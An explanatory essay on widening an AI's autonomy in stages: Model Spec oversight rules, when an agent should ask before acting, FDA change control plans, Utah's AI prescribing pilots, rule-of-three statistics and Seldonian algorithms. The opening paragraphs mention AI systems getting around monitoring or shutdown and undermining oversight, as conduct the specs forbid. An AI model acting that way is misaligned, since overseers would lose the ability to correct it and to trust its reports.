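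Both companies limit how far a model may act on its own judgment in matters of human oversight. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec requires models to make errors and risks visible, to remain correctable, and not to get around monitoring or shutdown. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude not to undermine appropriate oversight even when it is confident that doing so would be right. An agent that finds an unforeseen solution could therefore often use it, but should tell people what it has done. Reporting takes little effort and lets a reviewer correct mistakes.

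These documents describe intentions, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz (2026) also complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The airline ticket would be a better example. Under OpenAI's rules, a customer can direct the agent only within limits the airline sets, so the airline's intention should prevail. But this doesn't settle whether the airline would object to a paid upgrade.

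The agent could ask someone who knows whether the solution is good. Let *p* again be the probability that it is good, *G* the gain if it is, *H* the harm if it isn't, and *c* the loss from asking. Asking is better than refusing when *pG* > *c*, and better than going ahead when (1 − *p*)*H* > *c*. With *G* = 10, *H* = 100 and *c* = 1, asking is the best choice whenever *p* is between 10 and 99 percent. At 95 percent, the share of good solutions in the earlier example, going ahead is worth 4.5 on average and asking 8.5.

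Asking is much less useful if nobody knows the answer, as with Move 37, or if the agent asks so often that people approve everything without reading it. The airline case has neither problem. A manager could decide in a minute whether passengers may upgrade and then change their flights. Once that decision is in the written policy, the agent would not have to ask again.

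## Medical AI: permission that widens in stages

Nobody can decide quickly whether an AI should prescribe a drug, because the effects take weeks to appear and a mistake can injure a patient. Some regulators therefore start with a narrow permission and widen it as evidence comes in. SafeOpt expands its safe set by calculation, but people negotiate each step in medicine, so a lot depends on how much evidence they ask for.

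### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes software that works as a medical device, such as a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. A significant change to the software normally needs a new application, but a *predetermined change control plan* lets developers get certain changes approved at the start.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects, including possible harm. FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the developer can then make the changes it covers without applying again. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the current guidance to August 18, 2025. An earlier version came out in December 2024. Baumhardt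 (2025), in *Small Change*, found that it differed little from the draft, except that it covered AI in general, not just machine learning.

Suppose the developer of the stroke program plans to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan might require the new version to find at least as many strokes as the old one in a fixed set of test scans, with no more than a stated increase in false alarms. If the new version fails, the developer keeps the old one.

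One example is Caption Guidance, which FDA authorized in February 2020. It shows medical staff how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart, even if they have no training in ultrasound. In its 2021 action plan for AI software, FDA highlighted the device partly because its maker had used a change control plan for future modifications.

A plan can't cover every change. FDA expects the planned changes to keep the device within its intended use and to be specific enough for the developer to test. Diagnosing heart disease from the pictures would be a new use for Caption Guidance and would need a new application. A change that nobody had thought to put in the plan would also need one.

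This still leaves room for novelty. A retrained stroke program could rely on features of the scan that no radiologist uses, and the plan would allow this if the program passed its tests. But if retraining unexpectedly made the program good at finding tumors, the developer couldn't offer that ability to hospitals under the plan. The developer could still apply for permission, but patients would have to wait.

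### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah has been widening permission for a different kind of change, from prescriptions that doctors approve to those an AI issues alone. The state normally requires a license to practice medicine, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax rules for a company during a limited trial.

The first medical trial of this sort began in January 2026 with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* excludes new prescriptions, controlled drugs and changes of treatment. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the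 pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which replied that the AI must pass unclear cases to a physician. Hooper Lundy notes that the incidents reported by then ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

On October 5, 2026, Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue *first* prescriptions, for mild to moderate acne. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app calculates a severity score and that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul,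 told KSL that clinicians handle all other drugs and take over when a patient isn't improving (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

The pilot has three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes from the company's announcement.

| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
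| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

Bruce describes the last check as a weekly sample, but the company announced a monthly one. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

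The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla relief from the usual rules for 12 months, and only for the services in its proposal. All parties must sign any amendment, which makes it hard to enlarge the envelope quietly. Nolla also can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm its AI causes, so it has its own reason to be careful.

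Much of the evidence will still come from the company seeking wider permission. Zach Boyd, who directs the state office, told KSL that Nolla sends monthly reports on things like the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed. A company could meet a target of zero serious events partly by not searching for them thoroughly. The contract allows state-approved outside auditors to receive and check patient data, and regular audits would make a claim to have met the target more convincing.

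Utah approved two other pilots that week, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The state is also trying to turn the approach into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft from November 24 with three classes of clinical AI. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system can act before the provider's review if it follows an approved protocol. An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses and treatment decisions without "meaningful review", which requires a provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient beforehand. Nolla's first stage would meet that definition, but its second and third would not.

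### What a run of harmless cases proves

Suppose the AI treats *n* patients and none of them suffers serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 100 harmless cases the upper limit is about 3 percent, and after 500 it is about 0.6 percent. The true rate may well be far lower, but these cases alone can't establish that.

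The next table gives the chance that a trial would see no serious harm at all.

| True rate of serious harm | No harm in 100 patients | No harm in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 13% | less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

Testing a treatment on 500 patients is enough to reveal serious harm that affects 1 in 100, but would probably miss harm that affects 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients treated without serious harm.

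For Nolla, even the 3 percent figure needs careful interpretation. In the first stage, physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before the patient gets it, so a lack of harm to patients is evidence about the AI and two physicians together. The prescriptions the physicians refused are better evidence about the AI alone.

The AI acts without prior approval only in the second stage. The sources differ on how many patients this stage includes. If "up to 500" includes the first 100, the AI will have treated 400 patients this way, and the upper limit is 0.75 percent. Fadul spoke of roughly 500 further patients, which would give 0.6 percent. He also said the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Such tests can reveal a bad choice of drug, but not how a patient's skin would have reacted to it.

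The agreement target is also imprecise. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of agreement runs from about 89 to 98 percent. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy material on another pilot gives figures of above 98 percent agreement on 250 requests reviewed beforehand and above 99 percent on the next 1,000.

A bigger problem for anyone who hopes the AI will sometimes do better than doctors is that measuring agreement means counting every departure from the physicians' choice as a mistake. Five disagreements in 100 could be errors or better prescriptions. The state could compare how the patients' skin responded, but five patients would be too few to settle the question. The two physicians' separate reviews would also help, because they show how often doctors disagree with each other about the same patient.

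### Algorithms that may return no answer

Nolla's targets are a rough statistical test of whether a system should get more freedom. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues build such a test into the learning algorithm. They call these algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

The user supplies a measure of harm, *g*, for which any value of 0 or less is acceptable, and a failure probability, *δ*. The algorithm then works in three steps:

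1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a promising candidate policy.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper limit on the candidate's *g* that holds with probability 1 − *δ*. Return the candidate if this limit is 0 or less, and otherwise report "no solution found".

With *δ* = 0.05, the algorithm returns a harmful policy at most 5 percent of the time. The search must not use the second part of the data. If the algorithm kept testing new candidates on that data until one passed, it would have the same problem with retries as a safety gate that tests actions one at a time.

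Thomas and colleagues tried this on simulated treatment for type 1 diabetes. People with this condition inject insulin before meals, and a common formula for the dose is

carbohydrate in the meal/*CR* + (blood sugar − target)/*CF*.

*CR* and *CF* vary from person to person. If a meal has 60 grams of carbohydrate, blood sugar is 180, the target is 120, *CR* = 10 and *CF* = 30, the dose is 6 + 2 = 8 units. Lowering *CR* to 8 raises the dose to 9.5 units. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over years, while too much can make it dangerously low within hours.

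The Seldonian algorithm looked for better values of *CR* and *CF* under the constraint that low blood sugar must not become more common. A conventional learning algorithm, which treated low blood sugar only as one part of the reward, often returned values that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm rarely did. With little data, it tended to report that it had found no solution, and it returned improvements more often as the data grew.

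How much data it needs depends heavily on the statistical test. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is too low 8 percent of the time with the current settings and 5 percent of the time in a sample of days with new settings. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each day's share lies between 0 and 1 and that the days are independent, adds a margin of √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)) after *n* days. With *δ* = 0.05, it takes 1,665 days, or more than four and a half years, to bring the upper limit down to 8 percent. If the daily share has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, Student's *t*-test needs about 32 days. But the *t*-test assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, and a month of data may be too little for that if most days are fine and a few are very bad. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian".

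The test doesn't depend on whether a doctor would have thought of the new settings, but in practice familiar settings pass more easily because the data usually come from the old policy. The algorithm has to give more weight to the days on which the old policy happened to act as the new one would. For an unusual policy there may be only a few such days, so the upper limit is high and the algorithm rejects it. If the old policy never acted that way, the data can't support the new one at all, and someone would have to try it first under supervision.

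### Treatments off the list, rare harms and new patients

Limiting the AI to a short list of acne treatments probably does little harm to individual patients, because someone who needs a pill can still get one from Nolla's clinicians, who are available at all hours by video or phone. The main drawback is that nobody learns whether the AI would have chosen well among the other drugs. Nolla could find out fairly safely by having the AI record what it would have prescribed from a longer list, without acting on it, and then comparing that record with the clinician's choice. A short list is a more serious restriction where no clinician is available.

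The pilot is also meant to provide access to ordinary treatments rather than discover new ones. The company chose acne because it is low-risk and well understood, so there is little novelty for the list to block. The same list would be a poor choice for a system meant to find treatments for a disease that has none.

Rare harms are a stronger objection, because the number of patients can grow much faster than the evidence. After *n* harmless cases, the expected number of serious harms among the next *m* patients could still be as high as about 3*m*/*n*. After 100 harmless cases, the upper limit for the next 500 patients is 15. After 500 harmless cases, the limit for the next 50,000 is 300. If each stage were five times as large as all the harmless cases before it, the limit would stay at about 15 per stage. This would slow the expansion only at the start, because stages that grow this fast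 soon cover a large population.

The third stage also relies more on patients to report problems. A 10 percent sample will often miss mistakes that patients don't notice, such as the app mistaking another skin disease for acne. If the app made ten such mistakes in a month, the sample would miss all ten about 35 percent of the time.

Finally, the patients may change. The rule of three assumes that future patients resemble past ones, and the first users of an acne app in Utah are adults who chose to sign up for it. Fadul hopes to include patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in other conditions, such as urinary infections and influenza. Five hundred adults with acne provide no direct evidence about younger patients or other conditions. Within the pilot, a group that makes up 2 percent of 500 patients has only 10 members. If all 10 do well, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm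 for that group is about 26 percent. This could matter for people with very dark skin, on whom redness is harder to see in a photograph. A new group should therefore start at the first stage, with physicians approving every prescription, even if the software hasn't changed.

Some doctors think the standard should be higher from the beginning. Sunil reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania compared the Doctronic pilot to giving a medical license to something that isn't human. Bressman and other experts want requirements as rigorous as those for doctors, though they don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing. Doctors themselves gain permission in stages, treating patients under supervision for years after they graduate before they practice alone. But their training covers far more than one condition, so four weeks of supervision for a short list of acne creams isn't obviously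 too little, though it would be for a drug that kills 1 patient in 5,000.
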